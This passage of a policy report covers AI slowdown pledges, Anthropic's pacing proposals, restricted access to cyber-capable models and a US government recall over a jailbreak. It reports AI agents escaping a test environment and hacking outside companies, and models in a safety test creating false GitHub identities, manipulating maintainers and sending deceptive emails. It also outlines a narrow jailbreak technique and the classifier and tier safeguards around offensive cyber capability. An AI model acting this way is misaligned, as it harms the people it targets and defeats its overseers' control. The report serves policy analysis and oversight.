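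Signing required little sacrifice, particularly at Anthropic, where the chief executive had also signed. But through the letter, senior people at competing companies learned that their counterparts had asked for the same thing. That may make each company slightly more confident that the others will hold back, though someone who meant to race could also have signed.

### Amodei's September proposal

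On September 12, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies had to start slowing down. One reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer because AI systems were helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The other was an incident OpenAI had disclosed in July, in which its AI agents escaped a locked test environment, reached the internet and hacked into at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face. Amodei feared that in six to twelve months a more capable but no better behaved swarm of agents could take over the entire internet.

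He had seen little point in a slowdown in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. He now thought that even an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if companies used the time for safety work.

The plan had three steps, and Anthropic could take only the first alone. It immediately promised to give outside evaluators roughly the same access as its own employees. In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, although Amodei warned that some useful agreements would be legally difficult without government support. In the third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Until they did, he wrote, democracies could slow down only as far as US companies' lead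 over China allowed, because any longer delay would let Chinese projects pull ahead.

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that three rivals endorsed the essay within nine hours. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also develops AI, wrote that "Dario is right". Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed on the need to pace the frontier. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but said the details needed working through. None of them gave a date or named a model to hold back. Altman said OpenAI would not go public that year because it had too much safety work to do. That decision at least has a financial cost, though companies postpone listings for many reasons.

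Washington was less enthusiastic. David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture", an attempt by established companies to shape the rules against their competitors. In effect, Sacks was asking for a costly signal. Three days after the essay, ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that President Trump and Congress were in no hurry to act. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reported that by late October, lawmakers and White House officials saw the AI executives as a political liability.

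### What Anthropic did and promised in November

Anthropic answered on November 30, in the second part of the essay. Amodei again called a full stop to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but he announced several voluntary steps and outlined a federal law. Some of these were much further along than others by then.

| Step | Terms | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Delay to pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model | At least six weeks, from November to January | Under way; Anthropic promises to extend it if security and alignment are not good enough by January |
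| Pause on general release of new frontier models | Until the filters that catch misuse improve | Under way; some launches have slipped |
| Transfer of staff to safety and security work | Dozens of technical staff, then more than 100 others | Dozens have moved; the rest are moving |
| Wait before using a new model for capabilities research | 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" | Promised as an experiment, possibly to grow longer |
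| The same kind of wait in law | Perhaps 60 to 90 days, which an agency could lengthen | Depends on Congress |
| Government power to block dangerous training or releases | A defined administrative process would govern each decision | Depends on Congress |

The proposed law would also require risk assessments whenever a company begins training a frontier model or using one internally. It would require outside testing, as well as evaluators inside every frontier developer.

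The least familiar idea is a waiting period between finishing a model and using it to improve the next one, which would give people some time to examine it. Amodei wants to prevent a model from building its successor, which then builds another, without people understanding or intervening. He does not want to forbid routine work such as filtering training data, for which AI companies have long used their models. Anthropic's own waiting period is between a sixth and a quarter of the length Amodei recommended for the law. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the difference to pressure from investors and competitors to keep up.

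### How much time the delay buys

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, used its own model of AI progress to estimate the effect. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reported that the delay to pretraining would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or 5 to 7 per cent of the six weeks. Lifland thought the model slightly underestimated this effect.

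The figure is so low because the estimate assumes that research continues during the six weeks. Anthropic's staff can keep running experiments with help from their existing models. A training run that begins in January can therefore use better methods than one that began in November, and the company makes up most of the lost time.

The 14-day wait does better in the same model if Anthropic keeps it up throughout the period in which AI speeds up its own development. It would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay them by about two months and 3.5 to 5 months, respectively. The longer wait is assumed to start in January 2027 and to cover every incremental improvement to a model, assumptions that Lifland calls generous. Anthropic's version covers only models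 that advance the frontier, so a series of small upgrades might not trigger it.

All these numbers are medians of very wide distributions, and the forecasters favor a delay that makes almost any corporate pause look small. In July, their project proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. But Lifland called the 14-day wait "non-negligible" and useful practice, which suggests the aim was not to belittle Anthropic. The exact figure of two to three days depends on the whole model, but it takes far fewer assumptions to conclude that delaying one training run sets back AI progress by much less than the length of the delay if research continues.

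The estimate also leaves out the purpose Anthropic gave for the delay, which was to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment (how reliably it acts as people intend). Amodei says the company found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, helped by staff it could move to that work. If some were serious, the delay could have made the next model safer without making it arrive much later. Outsiders cannot judge that from the number alone, because it may include trivial faults as well as dangerous ones.

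### What others could see, and what a rival could gain

The pause on releases is the easiest step for outsiders to observe, since anyone can see that a new model hasn't appeared. It is also clearly costly, because competitors can sell newer models to Anthropic's customers in the meantime. The reason for the pause is harder to establish. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies' most powerful internal models can no longer be released safely. If they are right, Anthropic may have had little choice but to pause. A company can also keep racing during a pause on releases by using its unreleased models for research. Anthropic has also delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model, which bears more directly on the race but is much harder for outsiders to observe.

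Anthropic's delay to pretraining is almost impossible for outsiders to see. The company announced it on the last day of the month in which training was to have begun, and anyone who never saw the original schedule has nothing to compare it with. In response to *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post of the announcement on the forum LessWrong, one reader asked whether Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the time and computing power on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause after such a public statement. Evaluators with access to the company could also check. These are reasonable grounds for some trust, but they depend on people inside Anthropic rather than on anything a competitor can verify.

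If Anthropic delayed by six weeks, a competitor three months behind that kept to its own schedule would close almost half the gap in starting dates. If the AI Futures Project is roughly right, though, the competitor would close far less of the gap in capability. That makes the delay a weaker signal, because a company that meant to race could also accept it.

Anthropic decides when training is finished and which models advance the frontier, so the terms of its 14-day wait are less precise than they look. Checking that it kept the promise would require records of how its researchers use each new model. A rival that didn't wait might gain a couple of weeks over the course of the race, and more if Anthropic lengthened the wait while others ignored it.

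Moving staff to safety work is probably the most convincing voluntary step. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the first people to move came mainly from the pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference teams, and will work on safety indefinitely. The second group includes several senior leaders. A company that planned to race would badly want to keep those people in their old jobs. Anthropic could move them back, but more than a hundred of its employees would know.

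None of the companies whose statements VandeHei and Allen describe announced a matching delay that day. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, with developers proving their safeguards before crossing each threshold. Hassabis endorsed British prime minister Andy Burnham's call for a global pact to keep humans in control. A day earlier, according to *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026), Google DeepMind had credited self-improvement, which Anthropic wants to slow, for the leap in its newest Gemini model.

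### Self-interest and regulatory capture

Anthropic has tended to issue its warnings close to its dealings with investors. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* points out that the company's June call for a coordinated pause came days after it confidentially filed to list its shares. Skeptics saw the call as a business strategy. Lotz (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the second part of the essay appeared less than two weeks after the company's stock market debut. Anthropic's shares then rose roughly 7 per cent when the market opened.

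The cause of the rise in the share price is uncertain, because the rise followed a weekend of rumours that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption, and the shares had been volatile since the listing. The rise doesn't show that the delay was insincere, but if investors reward the announcement of a delay, an insincere company has a reason to announce one too.

Critics who think Anthropic is moving too fast were also unconvinced. Days before the listing, a coalition organised by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. On the day of the listing, more than 100 people protested outside its offices, calling for a ban on recursive self-improvement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects to the company's whole strategy of staying at the frontier so that others will copy its safety practices, because it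 also encourages them to race towards superintelligence. One LessWrong reader defended the strategy with much the same argument that Anthropic gave in February for dropping its promise to hold back alone.

Sacks repeated the charge of regulatory capture after the November essay. He argued that evaluators, audits and risk assessments are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and that they do not work for the many small custom models that businesses now use. The objection has some force, because a rule that costs every company the same amount burdens the smallest most, and a badly drafted law could treat a small company's modified version of a powerful model as a new frontier model. VandeHei and Allen note the usual reply, that people can download and customise smaller models in ways that leave few safeguards. Amodei's proposals are about frontier models and the companies that build them,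 so their burden on small companies would depend mostly on how Congress defines the frontier.

Two other parts of Amodei's proposal are hard to reconcile with the charge. He wants states to remain free to pass stricter rules in most areas, and he says that obeying a federal law should not protect a company from lawsuits over harm it causes. A company that wanted a law to shield it would normally ask for the opposite on both. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, takes a position between those of Sacks and Amodei, supporting AI regulation but not wanting to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

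Sacks said in September that a voluntary slowdown would be the test of the companies' sincerity. Anthropic then slowed down a little, but Sacks's view did not change. One reason may be that Amodei announced the voluntary steps and the proposed law together, so anyone who distrusted the law could treat the steps as advertising for it.

### Why companies ask for a law

A company that asks for a law gives up nothing unless the law passes. If it did pass, its inspections and penalties could remove the temptation to race ahead of the others, and a careful company could slow down without losing customers to a careless one.

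A conditional offer might achieve some of this sooner if it were specific enough. For example, Anthropic could offer to wait 60 days before using each new model for research if OpenAI and Google DeepMind do the same and let outside evaluators confirm it. Its rivals would then have to accept or explain why not. No company made an offer that precise in 2026, possibly because of the legal difficulties Amodei mentioned.

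A US law would still not bind Chinese developers. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of them. The AI Futures Project estimates that the wait he proposes would delay the most capable systems by 3.5 to 5 months. That would use up much of the lead, so by his own reasoning the United States could not slow down much further without an agreement with China. He also wants to keep export controls on chips to preserve the lead.

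Lifland draws a different conclusion from the same problem. He thinks making the risks very small will take many years of slowdown, far more than any American lead allows. He would therefore have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China still seemed determined to race, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing. This unilateral national pause would require a far greater sacrifice than any signal a company has sent. To be convinced, Beijing would need some way to check that American research had stopped.

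Congress had passed none of this by early December. VandeHei and Allen counted eleven weeks since the first essay without a new law.

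## Restricted access to Claude Mythos and the fight over who decides

A developer can limit a dangerous model to people it has vetted, rather than release it to everyone or withhold it entirely. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model better than all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws, so that defenders could repair their systems before attackers had anything similar. At first Anthropic chose the users itself. In June, a US government order led Anthropic to switch off the next version for everyone. By December, the company and the government were reviewing the most sensitive applications together.

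### A head start for defenders

Anthropic named the arrangement Project Glasswing. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), it began on April 7 with eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that maintain important software also got access. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

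Some of the early results are easy to check. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It also found a flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times without detecting it. The maintainers have patched both.

For many unfixed flaws, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash of its description of the flaw. A hash is a short string computed from a document, and it changes if anyone alters the document. Once a flaw is fixed and Anthropic releases the description, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the company already had that description in April. A matching hash does not prove that the flaw was serious.

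By June 2 the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. That day Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced an expansion to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people.

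The count of flaws found overstates how much safer software became, because attackers can still exploit a flaw that defenders have found but not fixed. Anthropic itself wrote that the slow part was now verifying, reporting and patching what the model found. In August the company set up a fund of $35 million in credits for organisations that help open-source maintainers secure their software, which was at least aimed at that delay.

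The head start was also short. Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within six to twelve months of June. It thought hundreds of thousands of organisations and researchers would need the most advanced tools, but about 200 had them. Access was therefore valuable, since a bank in the programme could fix its software before a competitor outside knew there was a problem. Organisations spent two months lobbying for a place, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026).

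### How trusted access works

OpenAI was building a similar system, which it now calls Daybreak. Both companies have changed their rules several times, and by autumn the rules looked much alike. Each company checks a user's identity, grants permission for certain kinds of work, monitors the user, and withdraws permission if something goes wrong.

Anthropic's rules are in its *Cyber Verification Program*, which it expanded on October 6 to three tiers.

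| Tier | Permitted work | Who may apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, confirming and ranking flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised test attacks, writing exploits and offensive tools | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised test attacks on critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Organisations | Up to 25 | None; Anthropic reviews each case with the US government |

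An individual shows a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number. For Red Team Access, a security firm also needs evidence of competence, such as a testing accreditation or recent public credit for finding a flaw. A small firm without either can qualify if it has been registered for a year, employs two certified testers and can supply a redacted report, a statement of work or a client reference.

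Applicants must also vouch for their own security. Anthropic's system can enforce some requirements, such as the expiry of access keys after seven days, but the company relies on applicants' own statements for others, such as background checks on staff.

Permission depends on the task as well as the person. In every tier, Anthropic bans extortion, denial-of-service attacks, election interference and physical damage. OpenAI lets Daybreak users test only systems they own or have explicit authority to test, and bars them from reselling the access or building it into products for customers.

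OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates how the access levels differ. The ordinary GPT-5.5 refused to write a working demonstration of an already public flaw. The same model wrote one for a vetted user but would not run it against a live server. Only GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI reserved for specialised work, ran it.

Most of the difference in what the models will do comes at the top tier of access. In August, OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced two tiers, Blue for general defence and Red for advanced testing. OpenAI measured how often its models completed requests for advanced attack techniques. The ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 per cent of them, Sol with Blue access 2 per cent, and GPT-5.6-Cyber, which is available only through Red, 95 per cent. A mistake in vetting a Red applicant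 therefore matters far more than one in vetting a Blue applicant.

Identity checks don't show what a user will do, so both companies also monitor use. By default, Anthropic keeps data from its Mythos models for 30 days. This is awkward for security firms, whose prompts may contain their clients' secrets. Some eligible customers can keep an exemption from this retention, and Anthropic is preparing a system that would run its safety checks on data stored in the customer's own infrastructure.

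If Anthropic sees activity that breaks its policies, it can limit or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion". A rejected applicant can reapply after seven days.

On June 9 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of partners and Claude Fable 5, a filtered version of the same underlying model, to the public. Smaller AI systems called classifiers check Fable's conversations for dangerous requests and pass those to a weaker model. Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers to block many harmless requests too, so that an attacker who got slightly past them would still not reach anything dangerous.

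This let ordinary customers use the model for everything else. It also meant the public already had access to the restricted model through a set of filters, so the restriction was only as effective as those filters.

### The order of June 2

On the day that Anthropic expanded Glasswing, President Trump signed an executive order giving the government a part in such decisions. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave agencies 60 days to design a process for models with advanced cyber capabilities. It has four steps:

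1. Agencies develop a classified benchmark of what AI models can do in cyberspace, and a threshold on it.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides whether a model crosses the threshold. If so, it becomes a "covered frontier model".
3. The developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners. Rules on confidentiality, security and intellectual property apply.
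4. The developer and the government together select the trusted partners who get the model early.

The developer takes part voluntarily. Under a separate clause, nothing in that section authorises a mandatory licence, clearance or permit for releasing a new model.

The 30-day period was a compromise. A draft in May had allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

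The law firm WilmerHale concluded in *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* that the government had no veto over launches and that developers kept control of their timing. This is a fair reading of the text, but Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) warn in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* that companies that stay out may find it harder to win government contracts or get early access to federal cybersecurity resources. That can make the voluntary process hard to refuse for developers that count the government as a large customer.

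A larger gap in the promise was that the clause against licensing covers only what that section of the order authorises, so it does not restrict the government's powers under other laws, such as export controls. The order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, which is standard for executive orders, so a developer that relied on it had little more than the administration's word that it would not need permission.

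### The recall of June 12

At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, three days after the release of Fable 5, Anthropic received an export-control directive to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

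The letter gave no specific details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak. The evidence it had received was verbal and concerned a narrow technique, essentially asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration and found that it turned up a few minor, already known flaws.

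The information had come from Amazon, whose researchers had got Fable 5 to find several flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. After two weeks of work on the report, Anthropic gave a fuller reply in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, could all find the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tried could write the same exploit code, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models.

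Anthropic ran these tests on its own behalf, with a great deal of money at stake. But most of the models were available to others, so the government, Amazon or anyone else with the report could repeat the comparison. If the results are right, the directive denied foreigners an ability they could get from a Chinese model.

The officials had some reason to act fast. They had learned that someone could get past the filters on a very capable public model, and they could hardly tell within hours how much the method unlocked. If it had unlocked everything Mythos could do, waiting two weeks for a careful analysis might have been disastrous, whereas they could reverse a suspension. Anthropic itself expected someone to eventually find a universal jailbreak, which unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities, although nobody had found one in thousands of hours of testing.

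Caution explains how quickly the recall came better than it explains the choice to ban users by nationality. A jailbreak works as well for an American criminal as for a foreign one, so the ban did not match the danger. The directive also took Mythos 5 away from the vetted defenders, who had no need to jailbreak it. Anthropic said it wanted the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

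Punishing careful developers by mistake can also weaken the incentive to be careful. The first section's invented payoffs gave a party 5 for racing alone and 4 for holding back, so the expected penalty for racing had to be at least 1. Suppose the same payoffs apply to carelessness and care, and the government imposes a penalty *F* on careless developers with probability *d* and on careful ones, by mistake, with probability *e*. Carelessness then yields 5 − *dF* and care yields 4 − *eF*, so care is the better choice only if (*d* − *e*)*F* is at least 1. With a penalty of 4 and no mistakes, the government has to catch 25 per cent of careless developers. If it also punishes 20 per cent of careful ones, it has to catch 45 per cent. If it punishes both equally often, no penalty is large enough.

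Anthropic made the same point less formally when it said that applying this standard to everyone would essentially stop all new releases. Every model has some narrow jailbreak, so a rule that treats any of them as grounds for a recall would apply equally to models with good and bad safeguards.

### The models return

The government first eased the restrictions two weeks later, on June 26, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it could release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners". Albergotti and Smith (2026), in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, put the number at more than 100 US institutions, including large companies and government agencies. The letter left the restrictions on Fable in place.

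The same day, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a preview for government-approved partners after a request from the administration, according to *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026). OpenAI had received no reported export-control order, but it had just seen its closest competitor lose two models overnight, so the request must have been hard to treat as optional.

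The government lifted its controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1. Wingrove and Metz had found it unclear what Anthropic had to do to satisfy officials. Anthropic's account lists one technical change and several promises.

The technical change was a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. It also blocks harmless requests in routine programming more often. According to Anthropic, researchers at CAISI, the US testing institute, tested the old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong. If so, a federal body thought highly of the safeguards that were in place when another part of the government ordered the recall.

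The promises were to:

- give designated agencies earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to the safeguards on them;
- tell the government promptly about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse;
- provide staff and computing power for joint research and government testing;
- work with officials and other companies on a voluntary standard for the industry.

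Most of these continue work Anthropic had already been doing with the government for nearly two years. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result an uneasy truce. The Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk in March, after Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Politico reported that Amodei had also resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. None of this proves that officials had motives other than security, but it left outsiders with very little evidence for judging whether the recall was about a jailbreak or a quarrel with the company.

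Anthropic's most useful response was to propose a way of scoring jailbreaks, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The score would depend on how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. Amazon's technique would score low on the first criterion if weaker models could do the same things. Anthropic had just lost two models for over two weeks, so it had an incentive to choose criteria that would have spared it. But a published score would let developers and officials argue about the same facts in the next dispute, which they had no agreed way of doing in June.

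### Gold Eagle and the partner lists

The June order also called for a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. In July the White House (2026) announced the clearinghouse, named Gold Eagle. The Treasury, the Department of Homeland Security and the Department of War run it with technology companies and operators of critical infrastructure. It is meant to prevent duplicate scans of the same code and to get the most urgent flaws repaired first. According to CyberScoop, a senior official told reporters that Gold Eagle would use closed models, including Mythos, to look for flaws.

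On July 17, CNBC reported that the administration was taking control of who could use the most powerful models. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* recounts that, according to two people familiar with the matter, the partner lists for Glasswing and Daybreak would now need explicit government approval. One source said that Gold Eagle would put the White House in charge of those decisions. Quartz (2026) also relied on CNBC, so its story doesn't independently confirm the report.

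A White House official denied it, telling CNBC that the government does not "provide approvals for AI releases" and that companies take part voluntarily. The official announcement of Gold Eagle does not mention approving users either. K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) notes that the clearinghouse and the process for covered frontier models come from separate parts of the order.

The official denied only that the government approves model releases, not that it approves lists of partners. The order provides for the government and the developer to select partners together. Two weeks before the denial, CyberScoop reported, Lutnick had written that officials worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". He was describing the end of an export control rather than a routine release, but that distinction might not reassure a company planning its next launch.

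CNBC's sources may have been right that the government was approving the companies' partners, even if they were wrong about Gold Eagle. In June the government approved partners for both companies, through a letter in Anthropic's case and a request in OpenAI's. It is harder to establish whether the government kept doing so for every list in July, because neither it nor the companies published the names or the decisions.

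### A framework that few people could read

The order's 60 days ended at the start of August. The White House said it had finished the framework on time but would not say what was in it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The order classified the benchmark but not the framework, which observers had expected to read. "Just because things are unclassified that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them", an official said in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

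Most of what outsiders know comes from people officials briefed on August 4. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) gives their account, which differs from the order in several ways.

| Question | Order of June 2 | Framework as reported in August |
|---|---|---|
| Which models does it cover? | Those above a classified threshold of cyber capability | Closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and national security risks, neither clearly defined |
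| Who examines them? | The NSA director designates them after consulting others | Officials from several parts of the administration review them |
| What happens in the 30 days? | The government has access, with rules on confidentiality and security | The model stays in a high-security environment, with detailed logs and limits on access by employees |
| Who are the trusted partners? | The government and the developer select them together | Unclear, including whether any foreign government qualifies |
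| What about open models? | No specific rule | Excluded |

Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, suggests that the limits on employees would apply to the developer's own staff. People who cannot read the framework cannot tell how strict those limits are. If they are strict, the review would also pause research use of the model for about twice as long as the 14 days that Anthropic promised in November. But "limited" could also mean that most researchers keep using the model, with a slightly longer login.

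The exclusion of open models, whose weights anyone can download, caused more argument. Nolan reports that some people thought it would help smaller companies by sparing them a review, while others feared that customers would prefer closed models because the government appeared to have approved them. The exclusion also leaves out the Chinese open models that worry Washington most, though a voluntary American process could hardly have covered them.

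Twenty-eight organisations asked the president on September 9 to publish the framework. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, described them as a left-right coalition, and the signatories do include the Center for American Progress and Public Citizen as well as Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute. In the letter, hosted by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), they accepted that officials might have to withhold some parts for national security, but they wanted to see the standards, requirements and process. They argued that sharing those only with the largest companies could entrench those companies' models, and that Congress could not write sensible AI law without knowing the executive branch's rules.

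One reason to keep a benchmark secret is that a published test of hacking ability could show an adversary what the NSA considers dangerous. Another is that developers could train a model to score just below the threshold. Neither reason applies to the definition of a trusted partner or the length of a review. The states at Stockholm in 1986 published the exact number of troops that made advance notice compulsory without revealing their war plans to one another.

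Secrecy also made the process harder to use. In September, The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* reported that companies badly wanted to join the trusted-partner programme, but that confusion about it was widespread outside the administration. Adam Thierer of R Street told Nolan that the administration was creating a "de facto licensing regime" behind closed doors. Representative Lori Trahan wanted to move the process to a civilian agency, where people could question it.

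The White House accord of September 29 added more voluntary commitments but did not settle the matter. Two weeks later, the administration had still not published the framework, so Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, was still asking which models it covered and who had access to it.

### Allied governments

Other governments wanted their hospitals, banks and power companies to have Mythos for defence, and they wanted to know what an attacker could do with it. In the spring Anthropic was partly meeting both needs. The expanded Glasswing included organisations in more than 15 countries, and Axios reported that governments were among the 200 or more participants. Anthropic planned to extend Glasswing much further abroad.

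Britain had the best-documented access. Its AI Security Institute helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch, alongside the US government and private firms. Levi and colleagues describe the institute's work with developers as voluntary, like the American framework, but say it gives the government a more established role in evaluating models.

In July the institute tested the cyber capabilities of Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It gave the models internet access and turned off key cyber safeguards. Nolan reports that the models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. The models created false identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, tried to manipulate the people who maintain real software, and sent deceptive emails. The institute traced the 19 actions to a few connected behaviours, but did not fully understand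 why the models had targeted real people and organisations.

The episode is a good argument for giving allies access, but it also shows the risks. A company selling a model has little incentive to publicise such behaviour, and the NSA's assessments are classified. The British institute published its findings, so customers and other governments learned about behaviour they might not have heard of otherwise. But it got those findings by running a powerful model with safeguards off and internet access, which exposed people outside the test to some of the risk. The institute is now building new network controls and live monitoring.

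The June recall showed that such a relationship guaranteed little. According to Anthropic, the directive covered every foreign national, including allied officials and defenders the company had already vetted. US institutions regained access to Mythos 5 first. On June 30, as Fable was about to return worldwide, Anthropic was still working with the US government to restore Mythos 5 to its international partners. A foreign water company therefore had to wait longer than an American one that had passed the same checks.

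The directive also used an existing power in a new way. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), called it an escalation in the use of export controls on frontier models and told companies to consider whether they needed to check users' nationality. Foreign customers could conclude that they might suddenly lose access to an American model on which they had built part of their business.

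At the G7 summit in June, leaders talked a lot about "tech sovereignty", the idea that countries should not have to rely on American AI companies. Axios' *AI+ Government* adds that they also knew they could not ignore the world's best models and use only their own. A government that refuses American AI because Washington might later withdraw it goes without the benefit in the meantime. That is a poor choice for finding flaws in critical software, where the value lies in finding them early, unless the domestic model is nearly as good.

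Open models offer another way around restricted access, since nobody can recall a copy that a government has already downloaded. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on the day of CNBC's report, and the model matched or beat Fable and GPT-5.6 on at least one independent benchmark, though that does not show it was as good at cyber defence. But a slightly weaker Chinese model becomes more attractive to everyone else the more often Washington interrupts access to closed American ones. Sacks called the launch "concerning" and warned that the rest of the world would not follow America's rules.

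The European Union has a stronger legal position than Britain, at least on paper, because the European Commission can demand information about the most capable models and test them itself without relying on a company's goodwill. These powers are much less useful when a model isn't offered in Europe, either because the developer restricts it or because the US government forbids its export.

The August framework could have clarified the position of allies, who had been waiting for it, according to Axios. But two months after it was finished, Conner was still asking whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, the British institute might have to wait until the American review is over, which would leave it less time to test a model before release. If it doesn't, the administration could easily have published a sentence saying so.

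Even with an emergency recall power, the United States could make specific promises to its allies. It could promise to call their security agencies before a recall, to explain the evidence to them in confidence, or to restore access for vetted defenders in allied countries at the same time as for American ones. An ally would know at once if the United States had broken any of these promises.

### Who decides in December 2026

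More people can now apply for Anthropic's strongest cyber tools, and the rules for applicants are much clearer than in April. *Claude Mythos 5.2* is available to vetted cyber defenders and life sciences researchers. It costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes), about a third of the price of Mythos Preview. From December 15, the lowest tier will require phishing-resistant logins and will no longer allow long-lived access keys. OpenAI has become stricter at the top tier, where organisations approved for Daybreak Red need separate permission to use GPT-6 Cyber, the company's newest specialist model.

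A security firm can read these rules before it applies, prepare its evidence and get a decision within days or weeks. It can't prepare in the same way for the government's part of the process. Anthropic moved existing Glasswing members to Specialized Access, the tier it reviews "in collaboration with the US government". That phrase doesn't specify whether officials advise or decide, or what happens if they and Anthropic disagree about an applicant.

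## Outside evaluators and auditors inside AI companies

Many developers' promises concern things only their own staff can see. Nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether it waits 14 days before using a new model for research, or whether its risk reports describe its models accurately. Outside evaluators, who test models, and auditors, who check a company's claims more broadly, could find out if the company gave them access. How much the public then learns depends on what the company shows these outsiders, how long they have and what they may publish.

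### What an outsider can learn at each level of access

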